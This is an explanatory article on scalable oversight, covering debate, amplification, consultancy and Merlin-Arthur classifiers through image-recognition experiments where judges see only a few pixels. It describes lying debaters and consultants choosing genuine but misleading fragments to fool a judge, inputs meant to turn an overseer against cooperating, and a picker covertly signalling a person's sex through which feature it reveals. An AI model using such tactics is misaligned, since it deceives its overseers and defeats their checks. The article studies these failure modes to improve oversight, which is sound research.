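# Recognising patterns when each worker sees only a fragment

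## What it means to recognise something from fragments

Recognition from fragments means working out what an image, a medical scan or a collection of records shows when nobody sees more than a small part of it. Suppose a photograph is cut into 100 squares and each square is given to a different person. These people cannot talk or see each other's squares. One has a patch of grey fur, another has a thin dark curve against green, and most have squares so plain that they would not know how to describe them. Each person may send a note to a coordinator, who has not seen the photograph either. Can the group tell from these notes that the photograph shows a cat?

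A few terms cover every version of this problem. A worker is a person, program or model that handles one part of the task without seeing the rest. A fragment is what the worker sees, which here is one square. A message is what the worker passes on, and it may be anything from a single bit to a full description. The combiner turns the messages into an answer, and it can be a fixed rule, a person or another model.

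Some people face this problem because their images are too big to take in at once. It also arises in AI safety, where researchers want to supervise AI systems on tasks that no single person could check. Several of their proposals deliberately limit how much each person sees. Recognition is a difficult test for these proposals because people recognise a cat at once but cannot say how.

### Why anyone would want workers to see little

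Factored cognition means solving a problem by splitting it into many small, mostly independent tasks, done by workers with little context. Ought, a research organisation that worked on the idea, introduces it on its *Factored Cognition* project page with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and may hand out up to 100 subtasks to copies of herself. The copies also have 15 minutes each, but they work so fast that their answers arrive immediately. If every copy may delegate in the same way, there can be up to 10,000 copies two levels down. Ought wanted the tasks small because a person's thinking can't be recorded directly, whereas records of what people do with a small task in a narrow context can be used to train a model to imitate them. Ought's *Factored Cognition Primer* gives supervision as another reason, since a supervisor can check explicit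 steps as well as the final result.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes amplification, a training method based on delegation. A human overseer answers a question by asking several copies of a model subquestions and combining their answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes it a slightly better assistant for the next round. The overseer need not read the whole input. Given a hundred-page design document, she looks at small parts as needed, and the hope is that she can break the question down until each piece depends on isolated facts. In tests on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, the model learned almost as quickly as it did from the correct answers. But a hand-written program split the questions, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge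 that the experiments give no evidence about whether people can split real tasks. They also concede that solving the pieces separately can be much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole, but argue that only the training signal comes from the split, while the finished model has the entire input and may learn to treat it holistically. The 100 workers would then supply training answers for a model that sees the whole photograph, but they would still have to identify the cat correctly.

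Debate replaces the cooperative assistants with two rivals. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two agents state their answers and take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If the question concerns something huge, such as a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky, the agents show the judge small parts of it, which must be genuine. The judge needs to see only these parts because a debate follows a single disputed line of argument down to a point small enough to check. Short statements are also safer. A capable and ill-intentioned system might talk a person into something dangerous, but Irving and colleagues think one short sentence is unlikely to do so.

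Christiano takes this worry about manipulation much further in *Universality and security amplification*. He calls an input an "attack" if it makes a cooperative overseer stop cooperating, as a clever argument for sabotage might. Ten copies of the same person would all fall for the same argument, so adding copies gives no protection. He proposes showing the overseer only inputs so small that testers could search the possible ones for attacks, an arrangement that people discussing the proposal call a low-bandwidth overseer. Christiano feels fairly safe relying on 10⁸ possible queries and quite unsafe with 10³⁰. If pixels come in 16 shades of grey, 10⁸ queries cover every arrangement of six pixels and 10³⁰ cover every arrangement of about 25, so a low-bandwidth overseer would see a few pixels of the photograph at a time rather than a whole square.

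### Moravec's paradox and its critics

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers reach adult level fairly easily on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it is "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He attributed this contrast, known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large, well-organised parts of the brain now do both quickly and mostly unconsciously. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and on his account it feels hard because people are not yet good at it. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) estimated that matching the human retina alone would take about a billion computations per second, the power of a leading supercomputer at the time. Marvin Minsky, another pioneer of the field,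 had written in 1986 that people are least aware of what their minds do best.

Recognition is hard to split into subtasks because people are unaware of how they do it. A person who sees a cat can report the result and point to the ears afterwards, but she cannot list the steps her visual system took. Without knowing those steps, an overseer does not know which subquestions to hand out.

In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that the paradox is neither true nor useful. He says nobody has tested it, and that a test would need a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe or judging how bright an image is, and many are too hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. Researchers find these dull or hopeless, so they discuss the tasks on which people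 and machines differ, and among those a negative correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines is bound to appear. He also doubts the evolutionary explanation, because reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could have without the older abilities it depends on. He points out that people stopped citing vision, once a standard example of the paradox, after deep learning transformed object recognition around 2012.

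Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, had offered a qualified defence a little over a year earlier. He argues that a skill's age alone does not explain enough, since basic communication is old and computers still exchange data far faster than people do. He expects machines to struggle with skills that are old and have also been under strong natural selection. He also argues that seeing feels easy because selection has made nearly everyone good at it, and people judge difficulty by how far the best performers outdo the average one. This strengthens the evolutionary explanation somewhat, but does little to answer Narayanan's objection about sampling, which seems right as far as prediction goes.

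Most of this dispute doesn't matter for the 100 squares, though, because the paradox combines a claim about machines with a claim about people. The claim about machines, that perception is "difficult or impossible" for them, is out of date, although they still fall far short of people on some tasks. In January 2026, *KidVis* (2026), a benchmark built around the abilities of a six-year-old, found that models still lagged well behind people on elementary visual tasks, and presented this as confirmation of Moravec. In September, *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) reported results for six frontier models on 55 benchmarks, most of them chosen for their difficulty. The best model was level with people at reading text (98.1 against 98.0) and at two-dimensional spatial reasoning (96.0 against 95.8), and it beat a specialist program at detecting objects. It trailed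 people on visual recognition (77.0 against 98.9) and, by much more, on microscope and pathology images (23.8 against 82.0).

The claim about people is that they cannot state how they perceive. This is the claim that matters for splitting the task, and machine benchmark scores have no bearing on it. Christiano accepts a version of it in *Universality and security amplification*, using an example he credits to Wei Dai. Someone who has learned to translate French from examples may be able to access what she has learned only by using it, in which case she cannot divide the job into parts. Christiano proposes to divide it anyway, so that no translator looks at a whole sentence, although the translations would get worse. After enough rounds, the overseer might know no French and have nothing to suggest but a dictionary. He hopes that a large group of such limited overseers could still reason well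 and draw on outside help, including human experts, but he treats this as an open question.

Recognising a cat looks a lot like translating French in this respect. The 100 workers might still succeed, because nobody needs to know how the brain recognises a cat if another procedure reaches the same answer. That procedure could come from statistics or a trained model.

### What varies from case to case

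Whether the workers succeed depends heavily on the size of the fragment, who chooses it, what the message may contain, and who supplies the combining rule. The story of the photograph didn't specify any of these.

The most obvious factor is the size of each fragment. If the photograph measures 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, each of the 100 squares holds 10,000 pixels, which may be enough to show a whole eye. With a million workers, each would hold a single pixel.

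The choice of fragments is easier to overlook. A fixed grid divides the picture of the cat without regard to what each square shows. A helper who has seen the whole picture would pick the squares with ears and whiskers, and so would do much of the recognising before any worker looks. In a debate, the agents choosing what to show the judge have also seen everything, but one of them may choose fragments that mislead the judge.

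The problem can be nearly impossible or trivial, depending on what the workers may send the coordinator. If each worker may only answer yes or no, the coordinator gets 100 bits. If the workers may describe what they see and say where their squares belong, the coordinator can start to sketch the whole picture. If they may send the pixels themselves, the coordinator can simply reassemble the photograph, so splitting it up tests nothing.

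A designer might write the combining rule in advance, such as a count of votes. Alternatively, a person might read all the messages and guess, or a model might learn from thousands of labelled photographs which sets of messages go with cats. People's inability to explain how they see matters most when a designer writes the rule by hand, because she must know how the parts make up a cat, whereas a model needs only examples to learn the rule.

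### When weak evidence adds up

Sometimes the right combining rule is plain addition. Write $x_i$ for what worker $i$ sees, and suppose the fragments are independent given the answer. This means that once one knows whether the photograph shows a cat, the content of one square gives no further information about any other. Bayes' rule then yields

$$\log\frac{P(\text{cat}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(\text{no cat}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}=\log\frac{P(\text{cat})}{P(\text{no cat})}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{cat})}{P(x_i\mid\text{no cat})}$$

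The log posterior odds equal the log prior odds plus the sum of the fragments' log likelihood ratios. A fragment's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that fragment is if there is a cat than if there is none. Each worker can score her own square and send one number to the coordinator, who adds up the numbers, and the group does as well as if it had seen the whole picture. Evidence that can be combined this way is called additive evidence.

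If each of the 100 squares has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, a worker who starts at 50 per cent moves to about 52 per cent, a change too small for her to notice. But the natural logarithm of 1.1 is about 0.0953, so the logarithms for all 100 squares add up to 9.53, and $e^{9.53}$ is about 13,800. The group therefore moves from even odds to about 13,800 to 1 in favour of a cat.

The number is that large because all 100 squares lean the same way. Suppose instead that each square leans towards the truth with a probability of 52.4 per cent and otherwise leans just as far towards the wrong answer. The average surplus of correct squares is then about five, which gives odds of only 1.6 to 1, and the group would need some 2,100 squares to reach the original total on average. Independence matters just as much. Neighbouring squares share light and background. If all 100 workers are responding to the same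 green lawn, they have only one piece of evidence, worth odds of 1.1 to 1, and the sum counts it 100 times. The messages also have to include very small numbers, because if workers write in only when they are fairly sure, the coordinator receives no notes.

Addition also suits debate. One agent states the total, and the other names the half of the squares whose subtotal is wrong. They keep halving until, after at most seven steps, the judge has only one square's score to check. Irving and colleagues describe this kind of narrowing for counts and averages. They say that zooming in on one consideration works perfectly when the considerations combine by something as simple as addition, but that it is unclear whether it gives the right outcome in general. Adding scores fails for configural information, which lies in how the parts are arranged rather than in any single part, because workers who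 do not know where their squares belong would give a shuffled cat the same score as an intact one.

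## A judge who sees a few pixels of a digit

In the first experiment on debate, in 2018, Irving and colleagues used a program as the judge. It saw at most six pixels of a handwritten digit and had to decide which of two debaters had named the digit correctly. Both debaters saw the whole image, and one of them was lying. The debaters chose which pixels the judge saw.

### The digit game

The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of the numerals 0 to 9, each 28 pixels by 28. Irving and colleagues first trained the judge on its own, then left it unchanged. The judge was a convolutional network, a kind of program that learns to detect local patterns in images. Its training input was the position and brightness of a few pixels per digit, picked at random from those that contained some ink. Given six such pixels, it identified the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the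 time. A second judge, trained the same way on four pixels, reached 48.2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing.

A debate begins with the honest player naming the true digit and the liar naming any other. They then take turns revealing one inked pixel at a time until the judge has six, or four in the shorter game. They can choose which pixels to show but cannot misreport them. The judge scores all ten digits on the revealed pixels, and the player whose digit has the higher score wins, whatever the other eight scores are.

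The debaters had no training and chose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that tries many continuations and favours moves that tend to end well. The search tried 10,000 continuations per move and consulted the judge at the end of each. The debaters could therefore find out how the judge would react to any set of pixels, so the experiment shows roughly what happens when both sides play almost perfectly.

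The liar can choose among nine false digits. Irving and colleagues tried all nine for every image and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them won. This makes the 59.4 per cent a fair baseline, although the judge compares only two digits at a time. On a fixed set of pixels, a digit that outscores each of its nine rivals is also the judge's first choice out of ten.

They also ran a version in which the liar doesn't have to commit to a digit and wins whenever the judge's first choice is wrong. The honest player won on these percentages of the test images:

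| Pixels shown | First to move | Liar commits to a digit | Liar does not commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | honest player | 87.4 | 67.4 |
| 6 | liar | 90.4 | 81.5 |
| 6 | average | 88.9 | 74.4 |
| 4 | honest player | 83.8 | 51.0 |
| 4 | liar | 86.7 | 68.4 |
| 4 | average | 85.2 | 59.7 |

With commitment, debate raises the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent on six pixels and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent on four. These figures average three searches for each lie, because picking the best of nine noisy results overstates the liar's success. Without the averaging, accuracy is slightly lower, at 87.7 and 83.8 per cent.

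Commitment matters so much because it tells the honest player what to refute. If the liar has claimed a 3, she can use all her pixels on places where a 3 would have no ink. A liar who hasn't committed can start with pixels that fit several wrong digits and choose one later, so the honest player must argue against all of them with the same few pixels. Moving second also helps, since the second player can answer every move. When the liar doesn't commit and the honest player moves first, debate with four pixels barely improves on random pixels (51.0 against 48.2).

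On the remaining 11 per cent of images, some lie beats the truth even in the six-pixel game with commitment, and a debater who cared only about winning would tell it. Most of these lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. The judge's mistakes on random pixels showed no such pattern. Irving and colleagues think the likely cause is the rule that players may reveal only inked pixels. Most of the ink in a 5 is where an 8 would also have ink, and the difference is that the 8 has strokes the 5 lacks. A blank pixel can have as large a likelihood ratio as an inked one, and an honest player could refute the lie by showing one on a missing stroke, but the rule forbids it.

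### One picker instead of two

Irving and colleagues compared debate only with random pixels, so the improvement might have come from the contest between the debaters or from having pixels chosen by someone who could see the digit. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reruns the game with the missing comparison, called consultancy, in which a single agent names an answer and chooses all the pixels with nobody to oppose it.

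The rerun divides each image into 36 cells and shows the judge four, so there are 58,905 possible selections. Besides MNIST, it uses FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles), each with ten classes. Each dataset also has a "whitened" version, transformed to remove the differences between classes in average pixel values and in how pairs of pixels vary together. This removes the simplest kind of additive evidence, so a program that only adds up weighted pixel values can do no better than guess. The transformation depends on each image's true class and probably leaves its own traces of that class, since a program that sees whole images does better on the whitened FashionMNIST images than on the originals.

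The judge is again a small convolutional network trained on random selections. The table compares its percentage accuracy on four random cells and on the four best-chosen cells with that of a similar network that sees the whole image.

| Dataset | Four random cells | Four best-chosen cells | Whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.6 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| MNIST, whitened | 58.0 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| FashionMNIST | 66.7 | 90.5 | 90.5 |
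| FashionMNIST, whitened | 55.6 | 96.8 | 97.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3 | 70.2 | 70.9 |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.0 | 67.4 | 69.6 |

To find the best cells, a helper who knows what the whole-image network would answer tries every selection and picks the one that makes the judge most confident of that answer. With this help, a judge that sees a ninth of the picture is nearly as accurate as a network that sees all of it.

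The table shows only that a helper can lead the judge to the right answer. The four cells don't prove that answer, because a picker with other aims can lead the judge to a different one. The consultant in the rerun searches the same 58,905 selections for the one that makes the judge most confident of any answer, regardless of the truth, and then names that answer. On CIFAR-10 it is right only 40.9 per cent of the time, so for most photographs the most persuasive four cells lead the judge to the wrong class. The picker's aim is the only change, since the judge, the number of cells and the picker's view of the image are the same as before.

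In the debate version, one agent names an answer and an opponent then picks half of the four cells so as to lower the judge's confidence in it. The first agent foresees this and names whichever answer will hold up best. Since the agents choose what to claim, the measure of success is how often the named answer is true:

| Dataset | Consultancy | Debate, four turns | Average over all selections |
|---|---|---|---|
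| MNIST | 90.4 | 95.3 | 93.5 |
| MNIST, whitened | 72.0 | 93.3 | 94.7 |
| FashionMNIST | 72.6 | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 50.6 | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40.9 | 47.8 | 49.1 |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.5 | 40.3 | 44.4 |

Debate beats consultancy on every dataset, by more than 20 points on two of the whitened ones. For the last column, the judge looks at every possible selection of four cells instead of relying on a picker, and the answer is the class with the highest average probability. This method does about as well as debate, and better on three of the six datasets. *An AI alignment research agenda based on asymmetric debate* (2026) treats a gap of about 95 against 90 per cent on MNIST as validating its approach to debate. Going by the rerun's figures, most of such a gap could be achieved without an opponent.

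The post then varies the agents' strength using quantilizers, agents that rank their options and choose at random among the best few. At full strength, an agent always chooses its top option. At the weakest setting, it chooses among all of them, so the cells are random and the consultant's result is the average in the last column. As the consultant gets stronger, its answers get worse, by 3 points on MNIST and almost 23 on whitened MNIST, while debate stays roughly level. When both debaters are equally strong, debate beats the average by at most 2.9 points at any strength, and by less than one point on four of the six datasets. These numbers fit well with the post's interpretation that the opponent mainly keeps the first agent away from rare selections that happen to fool the judge.

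The averaging result also bears on the 100 workers. Each selection of four cells could go to a separate worker, who would send ten probabilities to a coordinator. The coordinator could average them without seeing any of the digit. On MNIST, this averaging raises accuracy from 60.6 to 93.5 per cent, though no one chooses the fragments or sees the whole digit. It doesn't require 58,905 workers. In a further run on CIFAR-10 with a slightly different judge, averaging 144 random selections gave 45.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 46.1 per cent for averaging all of them.

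On CIFAR-10, averaging scores 49.1 per cent, far below the whole-image network's 70.9 per cent. It works at all only because a random piece of these images tends to favour the true class. The post contrasts this with a question about a book, where a few random lines will almost never contain the answer, so somebody has to find the right lines and the reader has to trust that person.

### Judges that learn from the game

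A frozen judge is easy to fool because it learned from random cells and treats the cells an opponent picks as if they were random too. The rerun therefore also trains judges inside the game. At each step, the agents play as well as they can against the current judge, which then receives the true class and adjusts.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues had rejected the idea of training the judge together with the debaters. They wrote that this would make a particularly bad test because it assumes knowledge of the truth, which debate is supposed to do without. The post replies that the theory behind debate assumes a judge with limited computing power but no exploitable bias. If debate wins only against biased judges, it isn't winning for the reason the theory gives. Both points seem right. A frozen judge is closer to a human supervisor, whom nobody can correct with true answers on the questions that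 matter most. A trained judge is a better test of the theory, though the post accepts that training one is not a realistic protocol.

Debate loses its advantage over consultancy when the judge is trained. On MNIST, with judges that could see which answer the first agent had named, consultancy reached 94.4 per cent accuracy. Debates in which each side revealed two cells at once reached between 93.3 and 94.1 per cent, and debates with four alternating turns stayed below 89 per cent. On whitened images of clothing, the best debate beat consultancy by 0.8 points. On CIFAR-10, one debate setup scored 46.0 per cent against consultancy's 44.9, a difference that is not statistically significant by the post's estimate.

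These judges had learned mostly to believe the agent. This worked because they had also learned to mark down a claim when the cells showed it was false, which happened often enough to make lying a poor strategy for the agent.

Two features of the set-up may have held debate back. The opponent picks half of the few cells the judge sees, so only two are chosen to support the answer. The agents also had to search a sample of the possible plays, because the judge kept changing. The sample was the same size for every protocol, about 1,300 plays per image. It covered 2.2 per cent of the consultant's options but only 0.09 per cent of the paths through a four-turn debate, so the debaters may have played less well than the consultant.

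When the rerun hid the named answer from the judges, they were more accurate if they knew which player had revealed each cell. A patch of ink means something different when it comes from the player trying to discredit the answer. In four-turn debates on MNIST, a judge with this information was right 85.2 per cent of the time, while one who saw cells chosen in the same way but in shuffled order was right 73.7 per cent of the time.

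In another variant, the opponent could also name an answer, even the same one as the first agent. When the first agent's answer was strong, the opponent did best by agreeing with it, and then it made no difference to either agent which cells the judge saw. The agents' answers were still mostly right, but the accuracy of the judges, who saw only the cells, fell to about 58 per cent, roughly what they would get from random cells.

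### When a chosen fragment is real evidence

High accuracy on chosen fragments doesn't show that the fragments are informative. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, illustrate this with pictures of boats and islands, all of which contain both sea and sky. A helpful picker could show a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. A judge trained alongside this picker would soon classify every picture correctly, even though sea and sky are equally common in both classes. The picker conveys the class through its choice of patch, so someone who inspected the patches would learn nothing about what distinguishes a boat from an island.

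Their remedy is to add a second picker. Merlin chooses a fragment to help the judge, Arthur, name the right class, while Morgana chooses one to make him name the wrong class. Arthur doesn't know which of them sent the fragment, and he may answer "Don't know!". If he has learned the code of sea and sky, Morgana can show him the sky above a boat and he will call the picture an island. He protects himself by answering "Don't know!" to both sea and sky, so Merlin has to find something that only boats have.

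Two error rates summarise how well this works. The completeness error $\epsilon_c$ is how often Arthur fails to name the right class when Merlin picks, and the soundness error $\epsilon_s$ is how often Morgana gets him to name the wrong one, each taken for whichever class comes out worse. Anyone can measure both on test images. What Wäldchen and colleagues want to guarantee is the precision of Merlin's fragments. Take a fragment he has chosen and pick a random image that contains it: precision is the average probability that this image belongs to the same class as the original. With two equally common classes, a precision of 1 means that the fragment settles the matter and 0.5 means that it is worthless. They prove that

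$$\text{precision}\;\ge\;(1-\epsilon_c)-\frac{m}{(1-\epsilon_c)+m/B},\qquad\text{where } m=\frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s}{\alpha}$$

Here $m$ is the soundness error adjusted by two factors, $\alpha$ and $\kappa$, and $B$ is the ratio of the more common class to the rarer one. The factor $\alpha$ measures how often Morgana succeeds relative to Merlin on images that contain one of Merlin's convincing fragments. The factor $\kappa$ measures a property called asymmetric feature correlation.

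A set of 14 pictures illustrates $\kappa$. One class has six pictures with a single fish each, all different, and one picture with six fruits. The other class has six pictures with a single fruit each and one picture with all six fish. Every fish therefore appears once in each class and has a precision of 0.5. Merlin can still show a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and Arthur will be right on 12 of the 14 pictures. Morgana can't exploit this much, because the fish that would mislead Arthur about the second class are all in one picture. In this example $\kappa$ is 6.

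Suppose both error rates are 5 per cent, the classes are equally common and Morgana is as skilled as Merlin. If $\kappa$ is 1, the formula guarantees a precision of at least 0.90. The guarantee drops to 0.71 when $\kappa$ is 6 and to 0.44 when it is 20, which is uninformative because chance alone would give 0.50. If Morgana is only half as successful as Merlin, the guarantee falls as much as it would if $\kappa$ doubled. This matters when an auditor uses her own Morgana to test a company's hiring software, one of the uses Wäldchen and colleagues propose, because her search may be weaker than the company's.

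Nobody can yet compute $\kappa$ for a realistic dataset. It cannot exceed the number of different fragments in one image, but that limit is 58,905 for a game with four cells out of 36, which is far too high to be useful. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that the real value is small. They also conjecture that Merlin would find it hard to compute a troublesome set of fragments even where one exists. Tests on two pairs of MNIST digits were consistent with the assumption, because the measured precision never fell below the bound. The bound was close to the measured value when Merlin could show many pixels, but very loose when he could show only a few. This was partly because Arthur then tended to give up on one of the two digits. So the guarantee is weakest for the very small fragments that a low-bandwidth overseer would have to rely on.

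In a second experiment, Merlin used a code. Wäldchen and colleagues trained a classifier on census records to accept only men, let Merlin reveal one entry per person, and penalised him for revealing the person's sex. Without Morgana, he revealed education for men and working hours for women, so Arthur could still discriminate by sex. With Morgana, Merlin went back to revealing sex. Under a heavier penalty he hid it, but Arthur's accuracy fell to 45 per cent, close to chance. An opponent can evidently stop a picker from signalling the answer through the choice of fragment. Debate also has an opponent, but Wäldchen and colleagues give counterexamples showing that its 2018 form doesn't straightforwardly yield this kind of guarantee.

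### Too little evidence or too little computation

The judge in the digit game lacks evidence. If it had the remaining pixels and had been trained on whole images, it wouldn't need debaters. Irving and colleagues had a different situation in mind, in which the debaters are better at thinking than the judge. They couldn't easily arrange that in 2018, so they gave the debaters more information instead. A supervisor who has to approve a long computer program, by contrast, lacks computation. She can see every line but can't work out whether the program is correct.

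Later experiments with language models suggest that debate helps more reliably when the judge's problem is a lack of evidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Both human and machine judges did better with debate than with consultancy. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage shrinks once the judge can see the text. Some of the benefit must have come from debaters showing the judge the right passages, much as the digit players show it pixels.

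Elasky and colleagues tested judges that could see the whole problem and the whole proposed answer. In debate, a stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, the same model acted as a critic and agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The researchers tried five pairs of models and scored the judges on how well they recognised both right and wrong solutions. Debate improved this score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no measurable difference for the other two.

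In the three successful pairs, the critic was better at spotting wrong answers than the judge was alone, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended not to check its claims. In one of these, which used OpenAI's gpt-oss models, reviewers examined the judge's correct verdicts. The judge had done its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of them without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one, because it tended to summarise the critic's objection as testimony. With only five pairs, and both conditions failing in the same two, the experiment can't show which condition matters more. Further rounds of rebuttal added almost nothing to the benefit of a single critique.

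The rerun offers an explanation for the difference. A judge with few pixels and unlimited computing power wouldn't need arguments, because it could work out the best ones from the pixels it had. Arguments help a judge who has the evidence but can't process it. The post tested a minimal form of argument by letting the agents attach one bit of their choosing to each revealed cell. The judges paid attention to the bits, but the agents used them mainly to repeat the answer they had already named, and accuracy hardly changed. A companion game with human players and a single pixel suggests that speech can do more than this for people.

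A worker who holds one square of a photograph has too little evidence, like the digit judge. The coordinator has a harder job. She may be short of computation, with 100 descriptions and too little time or skill to fit them together, and she can't look at the squares to check a description that seems wrong. The judges of code, by contrast, could go through the program themselves, and the players in the digit game couldn't lie about a pixel.

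## Cat or dog: arguing down to a single pixel

Irving, Christiano and Amodei also designed a game for people. Unlike the players in the digit game, who could only show pixels, these debaters can say whatever they like but can show the judge almost nothing.

### One pixel each

Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. Irving and colleagues suggest assigning the sides at random so that one debater has to lie, because otherwise both might be honest out of habit. The debaters argue in ordinary language. On the website built for the game, they can also draw rectangles on the photograph, and the judge sees the rectangles on a blank background. Each debater may reveal only one pixel per game and can't misreport it. At the end, the judge decides who was telling the truth.

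One pixel is almost worthless as evidence about an animal, but it is useful because either debater can threaten to reveal it. Suppose Alice is honest and says that a certain pixel is green. If it were any other colour, Bob could reveal it and win. If he leaves it alone, he has in effect admitted that it is green, and the judge can rely on it without having seen it. Alice still has her own pixel to reveal, so she can describe a thousand more in the same way. Irving and colleagues therefore write that the one-pixel limit "is not serious". They say the only real limits are the length of the debate and the judge's ability to follow it.

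In the example, Alice draws a small, thin rectangle and says its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit that, so he says the animal is a dog playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another story that fits everything he has already said. The argument continues until they disagree about a particular pixel and Bob has run out of plausible replies. Alice then reveals that pixel and wins.

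Irving and colleagues played the game informally and reported that it was "extremely difficult to lie" as long as the debaters knew how to play, and that the honest debater usually won. They gave no count of games or wins and left formal experiments for later, so this is only their impression of a game they designed.

### What a pixel could and couldn't settle

A player who described several games on LessWrong in 2018 became more optimistic about debate, but found it much harder than expected to settle disagreements with a pixel. Eye shape was basically the only feature that reliably worked. If the photograph shows a cat with slit pupils, the honest debater draws a tall, narrow box around a pupil, and the liar, who needs the pupil to be round, draws a square. Some pixels are then in only one of the boxes, and revealing one of them shows whose box is right.

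Whiskers are fairly strong evidence for a cat, but this player saw no way to prove with one pixel that they were there. A pale pixel could be part of a whisker, a white hair or light reflecting off dark fur. Whiskers are configural information, because we recognise one as a thin pale line against something darker. Alice could read out the brightness of 200 pixels on and around the line, and Bob would have to accept them all or challenge one. But the judge would have to turn 200 numbers into a picture in her head. A rectangle describes a pupil well but a whisker badly, so the debate depends heavily on what kinds of message the website allows.

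Vague words cause trouble too. In one game, a debater revealed a "pupil" pixel with a brightness of about 64 on a scale from 0 to 255. The opponent then revealed a neighbouring pixel from the real pupil, with a brightness of about 8. The first debater had told the truth about the pixel's colour but was wrong about what it belonged to. A liar can also repeatedly call light grey "medium grey", because the opponent can reveal only one pixel and no single lie is big enough to justify using it. One reader proposed requiring debaters to give exact colour values and having the judge rule against anyone who offers subjective impressions. That would make small lies easier to catch, but it would also make the debates longer and the judge's job harder.

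Other disputes were about what a spot showed, not its colour. A liar faced with a photograph of a black cat could claim that a spot on its chest was the nose of a chocolate Labrador. Both debaters would agree that the spot was dark, so revealing it would settle nothing. In most photographs this trick fails, because cats' and dogs' faces are built differently and the liar's claim is very hard to defend once the honest debater has marked the eyes and nose.

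The same player once argued honestly for a cat by saying it was a tortoiseshell, a colouring that dogs can't have. The judge had no way to check this, because no pixel in the photograph can show whether a statement about dogs in general is false. A liar could have made up a similar rule and stated it just as confidently.

Some of the player's colleagues debated whether a drawing of an animal with huge round pupils and a pink triangular nose showed a cat or a dog, and each sincerely believed their own answer. They could have agreed about every pixel and still disagreed about the animal. Irving and colleagues suggest that when an argument rests on several pieces of weak evidence, debaters should state how confident they are in each, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They add that this needs testing, because people often find probabilistic arguments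 hard to judge.

The informal results may also overstate the advantage of honesty. The player's group thought honest debaters had an advantage when everyone talked quickly, because they could describe what they saw, while a liar had to check every invention against the earlier ones. The player wondered whether liars would do better with a real picture of the other animal, chosen to resemble the original as closely as possible. A capable AI system might be able to imagine such a picture for itself, so honest debaters probably have an easier time against people than they would against such a system.

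### Judges who never see a pixel

*Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) was the first test of debate about images between vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text. It used four such models, each with about 7 billion parameters, and a text-only judge with 32 billion, which couldn't see the images. The questions came from three collections, one on perception and general cognition, one on college-level subjects, and one on mathematics with diagrams or other images. Two models debated only when they had given different answers, and each defended its own. The judge read a description of the image from each debater and two rounds of argument. In consultancy, a single model described the image and defended its answer while the judge asked probing questions.

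The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the disputed questions. Each row covers the questions on which that model disagreed with one of the others.

| Model | Debate | Consultancy | Its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 59.3 | 46.5 | 30.7 |
| Molmo-D | 58.7 | 51.7 | 37.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 58.6 | 55.3 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 60.5 | 59.9 | 55.0 |

Debate is ahead in every row, but its lead over consultancy shrinks from 12.8 points for the weakest model to 0.6 for the strongest. Much of the lead probably comes from a second opinion, because a judge with a weak consultant has only that model's arguments, while in a debate it also has arguments from an opponent that is usually better. The judge may also have worked out some answers itself, since it was a larger model trained to reason and many questions required reasoning once someone had described the picture.

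Debate made it harder for a model to win when it was wrong. As consultants, all but the strongest model persuaded the judge more often than they were right. In debates, a model's win rate stayed roughly in line with its accuracy. Adhikari and Lapata also trained two vision-language models on the reasoning in the judge's verdicts, though the judge never saw an image. They tested the models on a collection of questions left out of the training, and average accuracy rose from 45.3 to 52.1 per cent for one and from 63.2 to 67.5 per cent for the other.

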